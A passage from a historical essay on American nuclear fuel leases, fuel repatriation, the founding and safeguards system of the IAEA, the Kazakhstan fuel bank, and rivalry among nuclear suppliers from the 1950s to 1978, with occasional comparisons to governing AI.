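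A later Japanese lease, the *Lease Agreement for Special Nuclear Material* (The World and Japan Database, 1970), is more explicit about ownership. Title to the material "shall at all times be and remain in the Government" of the United States, unless the lease provided otherwise. One exception was material that Japan had consumed and paid for, which became Japan's property. The lease counted lost and unaccounted-for material as consumed. A government that hid some fuel and reported it missing would have broken its promise of peaceful use, but the lease alone would have required only payment.

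The AEC could also end the 1970 lease if Japan broke its terms and did not fix the breach within 30 days of written notice. But the fuel would still have been in Japan, and the AEC could not easily have enforced its claim in court. When Japan signed its first lease in 1956, it had the AEC confirm that a clause on American law did not subject Japan to American courts without its consent. To recover the fuel, the AEC needed the Japanese government to pack it and load it onto a ship, whereas a supplier of hosted AI access can end the service from its own computers.

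Leasing made record-keeping routine. Under the 1970 lease, Japan had to take a physical inventory at least once a year and report its consumption twice a year, because the AEC needed the figures to calculate the bill. The United States later lost much of this information. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) that cooperation agreements generally required partners to report their inventories only when asked, and that American agencies had not asked systematically.

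In 1992 Congress told the agencies to account for the highly enriched uranium they had exported. They estimated the total at 17,500 kilograms, well below Varnum's figure, and could verify the location of only 1,160 kilograms, less than 7 per cent. The rest was not necessarily missing, as officials believed that more than 10,000 kilograms were in fuel from German, French and Japanese reactors and were adequately protected. But American visitors to foreign sites between 1994 and 2010 found that security met international guidelines only about half the time. The agencies generally disagreed with GAO's recommendations and thought annual checks with every partner unnecessary. In 2015 GAO identified 11 sites that the agencies had not visited for over 20 years, which together held more than 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium.

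By then American control rested mainly on conditions that applied to the material no matter who owned it. Congress had strengthened these conditions by amending the 1954 act. They now covered plutonium made with American fuel or reactors, and recipients needed American consent to reprocess it. The United States also gained the right to demand its material back from a country without nuclear weapons, but only if that country exploded a nuclear device or ended its IAEA safeguards agreement. The early leases had required recipients to return the fuel on a fixed date, even if they had done nothing wrong.

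### Converting reactors and bringing fuel home

At first the United States took back used research fuel largely because, the NRC explained, it contained valuable highly enriched uranium that the Department of Energy could recover and reuse. When the NRC wrote, the United States had not taken back any used fuel from foreign commercial power reactors for storage or reprocessing, and had not committed to accept any.

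Since 1978 the Department of Energy has also worked to convert research reactors to fuel enriched to less than 20 per cent, which reverses the decision of 1958. The main difficulty is fitting enough uranium into the same core, because less enriched fuel has to contain much more uranium in total. Engineers therefore need denser fuel. For a reactor at Kyoto University, Japanese and American researchers developed a fuel made of uranium and molybdenum. A South Korean institute made the alloy powder, and the French manufacturer CERCA pressed it and enclosed it in aluminium.

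The Kyoto facility is the 111th that the Department of Energy has converted or confirmed as shut down, and the eighth in Japan, according to *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), from the department's National Nuclear Security Administration. The conversion took a decade of joint work, even though Japan was willing.

In May 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced that it had removed the last 13.5 kilograms of enriched uranium from Venezuela. Venezuela had ordered a research reactor from an American company by 1957, and the reactor's research ended in 1991, so the fuel had been surplus for about 35 years. NNSA (2026) says that since 1996 it has removed more than 7,350 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from dozens of countries or confirmed its disposal. That total combines two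 materials and includes some that never went back to the United States, so it can't be used to calculate what share of American exports has been returned.

Sometimes the United States itself has been unable to take the fuel back. GAO reported in 2011 that 12,400 of the 17,500 kilograms were not eligible for return. Most of it was in types of fuel that the United States had no approved way to dispose of.

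Returned uranium has recently become valuable again. NNSA plans to process the Venezuelan fuel into uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent, which new American reactor designs need. In the same month, NNSA brought 1.7 tonnes of uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent from Japan, reportedly its largest international transfer (Salem, 2026, *NNSA completes largest international HALEU shipment*).

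Turkey, the first country to sign an agreement, sent the 32 fuel assemblies from its first reactor to Idaho in 1984. Its second reactor still had 30 assemblies of uranium enriched to 93 per cent in 2005. When new, these had contained about 7.5 kilograms of U-235, more than the entire 1955 limit and at far higher enrichment. In July 2005 a Department of Energy team went to Ankara to ask for them. A US embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* describes the negotiations.

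The team offered Turkey eight new assemblies of low-enriched fuel in exchange for its old fuel. It considered this generous, since the uranium left in the old fuel was worth closer to six assemblies. Turkey had until 18 July to decide, and a ship would collect fuel in the eastern Mediterranean in October.

Okay Cakiroglu, the head of Turkey's atomic energy authority, wanted the new fuel to arrive before the old fuel left. He also wanted to keep one unused assembly of highly enriched uranium and to use a credit for uranium that Turkey had delivered in 1984. The Americans said they could not release that credit until a nuclear cooperation agreement signed in 2000 took effect. Turkey had ratified the agreement but the United States had not. In April the embassy had warned Washington that the delay could interfere with recovering the fuel, according to another cable on Scoop.

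The United States wanted to remove Turkey's highly enriched fuel, which could be used in a weapon. It warned that another ship might not come for months or years and that a later offer would probably be worse. But waiting would do Turkey little harm, because its reactor ran about once a week, if at all, and Cakiroglu thought the old fuel would last another three years. On 18 July he told the embassy that Turkey would "wait for the next shipment" and was happy to go on using the fuel in the meantime.

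## Safeguards and the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency

The United States had to bargain directly with Turkey to recover its fuel. Under Eisenhower's 1953 proposal, an international agency would instead have held fissile material and allocated it for peaceful use. The IAEA began work in Vienna in 1957 with the legal power to do this, but hardly ever used it. It came to inspect nuclear material that belonged to others and to provide its members with training and equipment.

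### Planning a bank without Moscow

On 19 March 1954 the State Department gave the Soviet ambassador in Washington an outline charter for the agency. In *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Fischer, who helped negotiate the charter and worked at the agency until 1981, describes the first Soviet reactions as dismissive. Moscow wanted all countries to renounce nuclear weapons first. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also told Dulles that the plan would spread stocks of weapon-grade material around the world. Dulles doubted this, and his adviser Gerard Smith had to explain to him that Molotov was better informed. The Americans could reply only that "ways could be found" to prevent it.

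On 1 May the United States told the Soviet Union that it would go ahead regardless. But the bank was meant to reduce both sides' stockpiles, and Washington saw no point in giving up its own material if Moscow contributed none. In November Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that the agency might do better as a "clearing-house for requests". It would connect countries that wanted material with countries that had it, without taking custody of any.

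Britain and the United States drafted a charter for the agency, then negotiated it with France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and later Portugal. The last five were included because they produced uranium. The eight governments imagined something like a trading company, which would buy and resell reactors and fuel under a "general manager". All members would have to pay a share of the running costs, but only those that took the agency's help would have to accept inspection.

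On 18 July 1955, the Soviet Union changed its position, agreed to join the talks and offered 50 kilograms of U-235 in low-enriched uranium. Soviet leaders saw the agency as a source of political influence and scientific contacts, and did not want the United States to dominate civilian nuclear energy worldwide. With the Soviet Union taking part, the United States partly returned to the idea of a bank, and the final charter provided for both a bank and a clearing house.

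Nobody yet knew whether inspection could work. After the Geneva conference in August 1955, experts from six countries met to discuss the technical problems. One idea was to mix nuclear material with substances that gave off gamma rays so that instruments could track it, but this proved unworkable. An American task force estimated that monitoring one medium-sized chemical plant would take 40 full-time inspectors.

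Some AEC officials doubted whether the United States should join the agency, or support any power reactors abroad, without effective safeguards. John Hall, who ran the AEC's international division, asked whether the country should give up Atoms for Peace. He concluded that it should not, because withdrawal would embarrass Eisenhower and leave the field to suppliers who worried less about diversion.

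### India's objections

In February 1956 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the eight governments in Washington, and the twelve wrote most of the charter over eight weeks. India opposed safeguards most strongly. A year earlier, the physicist Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, had turned down a standard American research reactor and asked for a power reactor without the usual safeguards. He called the safeguards "more or less of an insult to India's peaceful intentions", according to the Arms Control Association.

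India wanted to put off the subject of safeguards until the agency was running and could negotiate with each country separately. It also wanted to exempt natural uranium, arguing that inspecting it would favour countries with their own ore. India had a practical interest in this exemption because it planned to run its CIRUS reactor on natural uranium. It later used plutonium from CIRUS in a nuclear explosion.

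India also objected to the draft's rule that safeguards would follow supplied material through each later generation. If a reactor turned safeguarded uranium into plutonium, the plutonium would be subject to inspection, and so would anything made with it. Bhabha's delegation complained that a country that began its programme with the agency's help would never be free of inspectors. The complaint was accurate, but without the rule a country could have escaped inspection by running the fuel through a reactor.

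India had a stronger argument about fairness. Countries that needed help would have to admit inspectors, while those that already had bombs, or could build their own plants, would not. Several developing countries compared the safeguards to neo-colonialism. France, which resented American efforts to keep it from getting the bomb, joined India in opposing checks on natural uranium.

The United States, Britain and Canada resisted most of these demands, but India won a phrase limiting the agency's rights to what was relevant to a particular project. India also objected to a clause allowing the agency to take custody of plutonium that a country had separated but did not yet need. Bhabha said this would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the agency's future board, dominate the countries they helped. France and Switzerland worked out a compromise that still let the agency demand the surplus but required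 it to return the plutonium promptly when the owner wanted it for a safeguarded peaceful use.

India also devised the formula for choosing the board, which reserved seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, including uranium mining, both worldwide and within each region. The formula gave lasting seats to Brazil, Japan, Australia, South Africa and India itself, so India had a permanent say in an inspection system that it wanted to keep weak.

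### The Statute

Delegates from 82 countries met in New York on 20 September 1956 to settle the final text of the agency's statute. Thailand, evidently prompted by the United States, proposed letting the agency inspect any of a country's nuclear activities at that country's request. The more cynical delegates wondered what government would volunteer for safeguards. The conference accepted the proposal, and its drafting committee decided at a late-night session not to bother working out who would pay for such inspections. Twelve years later the clause became a legal basis for inspections under the NPT.

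The conference approved the Statute on 23 October and opened it for signature on 26 October. It came into force on 29 July 1957.

The IAEA's Statute directs the agency to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose. Some later proposals for an international AI agency pair the same two aims. The IAEA's second aim covers only help that the agency itself provides, arranges or supervises, so a member in good standing could have a large nuclear programme that no inspector had ever seen.

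Where safeguards applied, the agency had broad powers. It could examine a reactor's design before approving it, require operating records and reports, and approve the method of reprocessing. Its inspectors were to have access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone who worked with the safeguarded items. They had to account for the material supplied and its fissionable products, which include plutonium.

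If inspectors found a breach, they would tell the director general, who would inform the Board of Governors. The board would call on the country to correct the breach and would report it to all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Soviet Union had asked for the link to the Security Council, where it held a veto. Ten years earlier, Baruch had insisted that no country should be able to veto penalties for nuclear violations.

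The board itself could penalize a country by cutting off assistance and asking for the return of materials and equipment. The agency could also suspend the country's membership rights. The Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024) says the IAEA has no means to stop a country set on building weapons and no authority to punish it. This slightly overstates the limits in the Statute but is close to the truth in practice, because cutting off assistance only hurts a country that depends on it, and the agency has supplied very little that a government could not get elsewhere.

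### Why the bank stayed empty

At the end of the conference, the United States pledged the agency 5,000 kilograms of U-235, worth about $80 million at the price the United States set a few weeks later. It also promised to match whatever other countries contributed before July 1960. The Soviet Union had offered 50 kilograms and Britain 20, so the matching promise added little. Canada, India, Portugal, South Africa and Ceylon offered natural uranium or similar raw materials.

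The agency was supposed to acquire storage facilities "as soon as practicable", and its Statute specifies that the staff includes guards. But contributors could keep their material until the agency asked for it, and only minute quantities went to Vienna. The agency built no store for nuclear material and hired no guards.

The main reason was that buyers did not need the bank. A country that wanted fuel through the agency had to submit its project to the board, which would consider whether the project was feasible, safe and properly funded, and whether the country could have obtained what it needed another way. By the end of 1959 the United States had signed agreements for cooperation with 42 countries, which could deal directly with the US government and American manufacturers. Fischer writes that dealing directly was simpler and quicker, and cost no more.

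Congress also preferred to deal with other countries directly. Bilateral agreements let it influence who received American uranium, whereas the agency had to consider requests from any member, including Soviet allies. The agency's first director general, Sterling Cole, who had chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, complained that his own government was taking away one of the agency's main functions. Demand was also weak everywhere because countries were building nuclear power stations much more slowly than expected.

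The agency did arrange a few supplies. A 1959 delivery of three tons of natural uranium from Canada to Japan was the first to bring its safeguards into operation. Mexico and Yugoslavia later obtained power reactors through the agency, probably because they did not want to be seen buying from a superpower. The equipment went straight from the manufacturer to the customer, and Fischer calls the agency's part in such deals "purely pro forma".

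Even a small delivery could bring a whole reactor under inspection. In 1968 Pakistan obtained American enriched uranium through the agency for special fuel rods in its Kanupp power reactor, which otherwise ran on natural uranium. The agreement for those rods also put the reactor under safeguards.

### The first inspectors

The United States had no experience of inspection either. In April 1957 the State Department and AEC conceded that nobody had inspected anything under the bilateral agreements, and that the United States still had to solve the practical problems of checking. They considered the official objective too narrow, and it still left out plutonium made from American material.

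The review found that other suppliers were planning to require safeguards. Britain had put similar terms in draft agreements with West Germany and Japan, and Canada had told buyers that it would require safeguards in uranium contracts. But India seemed determined to avoid safeguards, and the Soviet Union gave an evasive answer when the United States asked about common rules. The State Department and AEC were not sure that any worldwide system could work if countries with important programmes stayed outside it.

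The new agency was slow to start inspecting. Its board held 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first staff for the safeguards division, and the Soviet Union and India opposed any rapid growth. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the IAEA, notes that the agency hired its first inspector two years after its founding and made its first inspection in 1962. Japan's Canadian uranium had therefore been under safeguards for about three years before the agency's first inspection.

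In 1958 the United States agreed that Euratom could apply its own safeguards to American material, which kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. Cole protested to Eisenhower, and Strauss argued that Euratom should not be allowed to inspect itself, but the State Department thought it more important to strengthen European institutions and tie West Germany into them. Euratom also had a working safeguards system, which the IAEA did not.

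### How a safeguards check works

Safeguards checks combine bookkeeping with measurement. The country first gives the agency the design of a plant, so that inspectors know where nuclear material enters, leaves and collects. The operator then records every movement of that material. At a reactor, for instance, the operator logs when fuel goes in and out and how much energy the reactor produces. Inspectors can use these records to estimate how much plutonium has formed.

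The operator periodically stops to take a physical inventory. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the country's reports and with the figures from whoever sent or received each shipment. They count containers and weigh a random selection. They also measure the radiation from the contents and send small samples to a laboratory. Between visits, cameras and numbered seals show whether anyone has opened a store or moved a container.

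The inspectors can then work out a material balance. Suppose that an invented research centre has a reactor and a small reprocessing plant, and that its plutonium accounts for one year look like this:

| Plutonium | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 12.0 |
| Plus receipts from other sites | 3.0 |
| Plus production in the reactor | 5.0 |
| Minus shipments to other sites | 6.0 |
| Minus measured losses in waste | 0.2 |
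| Stock that should remain | 13.8 |
| Stock that inspectors measure | 13.5 |
| Difference | 0.3 |

Specialists call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is almost never zero, because measurements have errors and some plutonium sticks to pipes. If the combined error could be as much as 0.4 kilograms either way, a gap of 0.3 kilograms is not evidence of theft, but a gap of 2 kilograms would be, unless the operator could find the material or a mistake in the books.

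The agency's threshold for a significant loss is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, which it treats as roughly enough for a country to make one bomb. Critics consider both figures too high, since a skilled designer needs less. The agency aims to detect a loss of that size soon enough for other governments to respond, which for separated plutonium means within about a month.

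This is achievable at the research centre, where the whole stock is less than twice the threshold, but much harder at a large reprocessing plant. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate roughly 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. A 1 per cent error in measuring that flow would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs by the agency's figure. Inspectors at such plants must therefore rely heavily on cameras, seals, frequent interim inventories and a nearly constant presence.

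Even accounts that balance perfectly cover only recorded nuclear material, so a country with a secret reactor or enrichment plant could pass every check at its declared sites.

### From single reactors to whole countries

The board approved the agency's first safeguards system in 1961, after much debate. It applied only to reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, so it left out large power stations and the plants that make or reprocess fuel. Soviet officials at the time described safeguards as a spider's web that capitalists had designed to throttle the nuclear progress of developing countries.

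In 1963 the Soviet Union reversed its position on safeguards. The Cuban missile crisis had given the superpowers a reason to seek agreement, and France had tested a bomb in 1960. China followed in 1964, and there was talk that West Germany, Italy and Israel might be next. With Soviet support, the board extended safeguards to large reactors in 1964 and to reprocessing and fuel plants over the next four years. The United States also began to hand over inspections under its bilateral agreements to the agency, as most of those agreements had provided for. In the 1960s the agency usually inspected a site because a supplier and its customer had asked it to.

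These safeguards still applied only to a particular reactor or load of fuel. A country could have one reactor under inspection and an identical, uninspected one next to it, provided it had built or fuelled the second without conditions.

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, changed this for the countries that joined. Members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, the treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, material and information as fully as possible.

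The Arms Control Association calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty a refined, negotiated version of Atoms for Peace. Both exchanged help for inspection, but under the treaty inspection no longer depended on who had supplied the material or equipment. A country that mined its own uranium and built its own reactor had to declare both, and it could not escape safeguards by finding a less demanding supplier. The treaty's main weakness was that joining was voluntary. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and any member can leave with three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003.

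In 1971 the agency's board agreed on a model for the new inspections. Each country would declare all its nuclear material and keep national accounts of it, which the agency would verify. The model normally restricted routine inspections to agreed points within declared plants, to satisfy industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan. In practice inspectors had less freedom than the Statute's phrase "all places and data" suggests.

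In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and the agency had been regularly inspecting its declared material. A year later the agency had more success in North Korea, where it took samples from equipment and waste. Chemical analysis of the samples showed that the country had separated plutonium on more occasions than it had declared.

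The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a model for a second agreement, which its board approved in 1997. A country that signs such an agreement must also report on its uranium mines and on activities that may involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges for enrichment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places on as little as 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for other buildings on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, which can reveal work that ended years before.

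More than 140 countries now have an Additional Protocol in force. Each country decides whether to accept one, so the agency's strongest powers still depend on consent. Argentina and Brazil, which both have enrichment plants, had not signed one by 2024.

### Promoter and police

From the start, critics have argued that one body should not both spread nuclear technology and guard against its misuse. Fischer quotes the AEC's official history, which concluded that promotion and control were contradictory and that "the success of the one tended to hurt the cause of the other". Each new reactor adds a site for inspectors to watch and leaves the host country with more trained people. An agency that wants its members to build reactors may also hesitate to accuse them of cheating. Congress split up the AEC in 1974, partly because the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.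 An Austrian environment minister once proposed that the IAEA leave Vienna unless it removed the promotion of nuclear energy from its Statute.

The case for combining promotion with inspection is that there would have been no inspectors without the promotion. According to the Wilson Center's page on *Inspectors for Peace*, Roehrlich argues that this double mission, though it looks contradictory, was central to the agency's legitimacy and success. Most member countries joined for the fellowships, equipment and expert advice the agency offered, and did not want a nuclear police force run by the great powers. The agency's first General Conference asked the board to give priority to work that would benefit developing countries. Technical assistance grew from about $2.3 million in 1961 to $24.4 million in 1981, and to about $60 million a year by the mid-1990s.

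The history supports this reply only in part, because the agency did not make aid conditional on inspection. It soon decided that technical assistance did not count as an "Agency project" under the Statute, so a country could receive training and equipment without accepting any safeguards. Countries let inspectors in because a supplier insisted, or later because they had joined the NPT. Assistance probably kept developing countries in an organisation whose safeguards many of them disliked, and gave them a reason to go on voting for its budget. In an online roundtable on Roehrlich's book in the security-studies forum RJISSF, one contributor asks whether the agency's leaders deliberately used the contradiction to survive. Roehrlich answers that writing about such an organisation is "like following a moving target".

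Inspections have been weak more because governments resisted them than because the agency also promotes nuclear power. Governments that opposed safeguards blocked the recruitment of inspectors in the 1950s, and industrial countries that did not need aid insisted on the limits placed on inspections in 1971. Fischer observes that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance until something went wrong and then gave it more authority, as they did after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program.

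The agency now has about 180 member countries and some 2,500 staff. It applies safeguards in about 190 countries, including some non-members, and these cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its inspectors spend around 14,000 days a year in the field, an average of about 11 days per location, though they spend far more time at reprocessing and enrichment plants than at small research reactors.

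### A fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The idea of a bank returned in the 2000s. Eisenhower had wanted it to draw material out of military stockpiles, but the new concern was that countries afraid of losing their fuel supply would build enrichment plants, which can also make uranium for bombs. With a reserve under international control, some of them might decide they did not need their own plants.

In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, offered the IAEA $50 million towards a nuclear fuel bank if governments contributed another $100 million. The investor Warren Buffett backed the offer. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan provided the rest. Some developing countries at first feared that the bank would become an excuse to deny them enrichment technology. The IAEA's board approved the plan in 2010 on the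 understanding that countries using the bank would not have to give up any rights.

The bank is at a metallurgical plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, and received its uranium in late 2019. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough for the core of one large power reactor. At its maximum enrichment of just under 5 per cent, the uranium would contain about 4,400 kilograms of U-235, somewhat less than the United States pledged in 1956. This time the agency owns the material and stores it.

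A country can buy from the bank only if its normal supply has broken down for non-commercial reasons and it cannot get fuel on the market. It must have safeguards on all its nuclear material, with no unresolved question of diversion. It pays the market price in advance, so that the agency can replace what it sells, and it may not enrich the uranium further or reprocess the used fuel without the agency's consent. In the bank's first five years, no country asked to buy fuel from it.

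## Rival suppliers, supply cut-offs and the limits of leverage

Countries have had little use for the fuel bank in Kazakhstan because they could keep buying fuel from other countries, as they had since the 1950s. Those purchases were also suppliers' main source of leverage over recipients. Most power reactors that American companies sold abroad were light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and so need regular deliveries of enriched uranium. A supplier could threaten to withhold fuel, spare parts or credit. These threats worked only while the recipient could not get the same things elsewhere or make them itself.

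### Two blocs competing to share

The United States and the Soviet Union competed as nuclear suppliers almost from the start. In *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, Colgan and Miller (2019) treat each as the head of a hierarchy of weaker states and identify three ways one bloc affected the other. In "competitive shaming", one superpower made the other look selfish for withholding a technology that other states wanted. In "outbidding", it tried to offer more than its rival. The superpowers could also cooperate so that sharing technology would not weaken their control over the states below them.

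Colgan and Miller argue that Soviet shaming led to Atoms for Peace. American officials' fear of a Soviet propaganda victory in 1953 partly supports this. But the Soviet Union had no sharing programme when Eisenhower proposed his, so the Americans were reacting largely to embarrassment they expected. Eisenhower also hoped to limit the Soviet arsenal, which had little to do with pleasing allies.

The evidence for outbidding is more direct. On 17 January 1955 the Soviet Union publicly promised China and several East European countries experimental reactors, fissile material and designs for particle accelerators.

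Colgan and Miller use the IAEA as their example of cooperation, but its early years fit their account less well. The Soviet Union helped to write the agency's Statute but then resisted the hiring of inspectors. It supported stronger safeguards only from 1963, by which time it had seen from China what a recipient could do with Soviet help.

### Soviet help for China

Mao Zedong asked for help with nuclear weapons when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev visited China in October 1954. Khrushchev, taken aback, told him that China already had Soviet protection and should spend its money on economic growth, but offered a small research reactor. Shen and Xia (2012), drawing on Chinese and Russian archives in *Between Aid and Restriction*, argue that he agreed even to this because he wanted Mao's support in the struggle to succeed Stalin. If so, Khrushchev was competing with rivals in Moscow as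 well as with Washington.

Chinese leaders approved a weapons programme on 15 January 1955, two days before the public Soviet offer. In April the Soviet Union agreed to supply a heavy-water research reactor, a cyclotron (a particle accelerator), fuel and training. Many Chinese physicists worked at a new joint institute at Dubna, near Moscow, where China paid a fifth of the costs.

In June 1957 Khrushchev survived an attempt to remove him, and Mao quickly backed him. That October the Soviet Union promised China uranium enrichment equipment and a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints. The United States offered nothing like this under Atoms for Peace. Moscow still held some things back, and its specialists could lecture only on a 1951 bomb design.

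The two governments soon fell out. In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the Chinese Nationalists, without consulting the Soviet Union. China also kept an unexploded American missile that the Soviet Union wanted to study, and handed it over months later with the heat-seeking sensor missing. The model bomb reportedly sat in sealed, guarded railway wagons for about half a year while officials waited for an order to send it. On 26 June 1959 a Soviet diplomat gave Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, a letter halting the delivery to avoid endangering talks with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban. By late August 1960 every Soviet nuclear specialist had left China, and only nine of the 30 nuclear industrial projects the Soviet Union had promised to help build were complete.

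China gave its bomb project the code name 596, after the month of the Soviet refusal, and tested a bomb in October 1964. Shen and Xia conclude that the cut-off slowed China down but came too late to stop it, and that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier Soviet help. They cite a Soviet diplomat in Beijing who called the decision a blunder because it left Moscow without any leverage. Mao had wanted an independent bomb from the beginning, but the cut-off removed his main reason to take Soviet wishes into account.

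### A buyer's market

Competition also let buyers bargain over the conditions of a sale. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) divides the countries in this trade into suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", the great powers trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Because suppliers want a larger share of the market, a buyer can use one supplier's offer to seek a lower price, a reactor that makes more plutonium or weaker inspections from another. Even a buyer negotiating with a single supplier benefits, because the supplier knows there are others.

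The great powers can prevent this by organising the suppliers into a cartel with common rules. The most important rule is not to sell plants for enrichment or reprocessing, because a country with only a reactor still lacks material for a bomb. Gheorghe expects a cartel to be strongest when one great power dominates, to work when there are two whose rivalry is mild, and to be weakest when several compete intensely.

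Her count of new nuclear-armed states fits this pattern. Seven appeared between 1945 and 1974, while the superpowers were bitter rivals. Two more followed between 1975 and 1990, when they cooperated on exports. From 1991 to 2014, with the United States dominant, North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa gave them up. But ten countries are a small sample, and she does not include two of the first seven, the United States and Britain, among those the market helped. The NPT also took effect in 1970, so the suppliers' cartel was not the only change between the first period and the second.

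Her case studies show more of how suppliers and buyers bargained. In the early 1950s India negotiated with France over a reactor and let the other Western suppliers know. British officials worried about "running a bad third to the French and the Americans", and in 1955 Britain gave India the design of its first research reactor. That July Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow while the United States was arranging a reactor near Bombay. Indian officials would not tell the Americans whether he had reached an agreement there, but they later volunteered details of what the Soviet Union could provide.

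Romania wanted to avoid depending on one supplier. In December 1967 the Soviet Union offered it a light-water power reactor on condition that it import Soviet enriched uranium and return the used fuel. These terms resembled the early American leases and would have given Moscow considerable control. Romania negotiated instead with Canada, Italy, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Canada put together such generous terms that the head of its state reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" Romania ordered five Canadian reactors, which use natural uranium and produce more plutonium than light-water reactors.

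### The suppliers close ranks

In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The explosion persuaded American officials that they had to deal with the other suppliers. The United States could no longer set the terms alone. *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar, 2019) reports that France's share of nuclear plants exported to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 per cent in the late 1960s to 18 per cent in the late 1970s, while West Germany's rose from 7.5 to 20 per cent. In December 1974 an American government study warned that customers could turn to "other suppliers who impose less rigorous controls".

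Some suppliers had been meeting in Vienna since 1971 as the Zangger Committee. They had drawn up a "trigger list" of goods they would export only under IAEA safeguards. But the committee was for countries that had joined the NPT or planned to, and France had not joined. In 1975 seven countries, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

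France insisted that the group decide unanimously and leave existing contracts alone. It also rejected an American proposal to allow reprocessing only in plants shared by several countries. The group's January 1976 guidelines called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants and for IAEA inspection of any that members sold. The guidelines were not legally binding, and members went on competing to sell reactors.

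The United States also gave France something in return. In May 1976 Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, advised President Gerald Ford to let an American company sell France an advanced computer for its nuclear weapons programme. Kissinger hoped the sale would make France more willing to tighten the guidelines. In December France announced it would stop authorising sales of reprocessing plants. West Germany followed in June 1977 but exempted a contract it had already signed with Brazil.

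Sarkar compares American policy in these years to whack-a-mole. For example, after Canada and the United States refused, following 1974, to license compressors for an Indian heavy-water plant, India turned to Borsig, a West Berlin company that made the same type under licence from the firm that had lost the order. West Germany approved the export in July 1975 because compressors have many ordinary uses and were on no control list. But the United States, Britain and France could block it through the body that still governed West Berlin, and by May 1976 West Germany had told Borsig it would not get an export licence. Under pressure from industry, officials later considered letting Borsig make the compressors in West Germany, where the three allies had no veto.

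South Korea is the best evidence that suppliers acting together could block a route to the bomb. In 1969 President Richard Nixon told American allies to do more for their own defence, and President Park Chung-hee began looking for a way to make nuclear weapons quickly if South Korea needed them. His government approached France for a reprocessing plant and Canada for heavy-water reactors. By Gheorghe's account, the United States got France to agree to withdraw if it was compensated. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea gave up the French plant. Washington threatened to withhold finance for reactors it had already sold and to end all nuclear trade with South Korea. In January 1976 South Korea began to back down.

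Gheorghe credits the new cartel, but the suppliers' group had adopted its guidelines only that month. The pressure on South Korea came from separate talks between governments, and South Korea also depended on the United States for its defence. The case supports her broader claim that suppliers are stronger together, but it is weaker evidence of what the group's rules achieved.

Romania's experience is also mixed. In 1978, two years after the guidelines, a French company sold it shielded chambers in which technicians could extract plutonium from used fuel. The French offer was cheaper than an American competitor's and came with less intrusive inspections. Romania separated some plutonium in 1985 and gave up its ambitions only after its dictator, Nicolae Ceauşescu, fell in 1989. Gheorghe argues that by then Romania could not have bought what it still lacked, but the change of government is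 at least as good an explanation.

### The 1978 act

Congress went further than the suppliers' group. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed in March 1978, required countries without recognised nuclear weapons to accept "full-scope" safeguards if they wanted American nuclear exports. These safeguards covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, including any it had built itself. Recipients also needed American consent to transfer or store material of American origin.

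Members of the NPT had already accepted such safeguards, but the act added a large new condition to contracts that countries outside the treaty had signed years before. West German officials saw the act as a threat to their own export deals.

The other suppliers did not make full-scope safeguards a common condition of new sales until after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991. For more than a decade, a country that refused the American terms could therefore look for a supplier that required less.

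### Tarapur

India did that. In the 1960s the American company General Electric built two 210-megawatt light-water reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, which began commercial operation in October 1969. According to a government statement to the Parliament of India (1981), the United States had agreed in 1963 to supply enriched uranium for the station. India had agreed to use only American enriched uranium there until 1993 and to keep it under safeguards. The IAEA took over the inspections in 1971.

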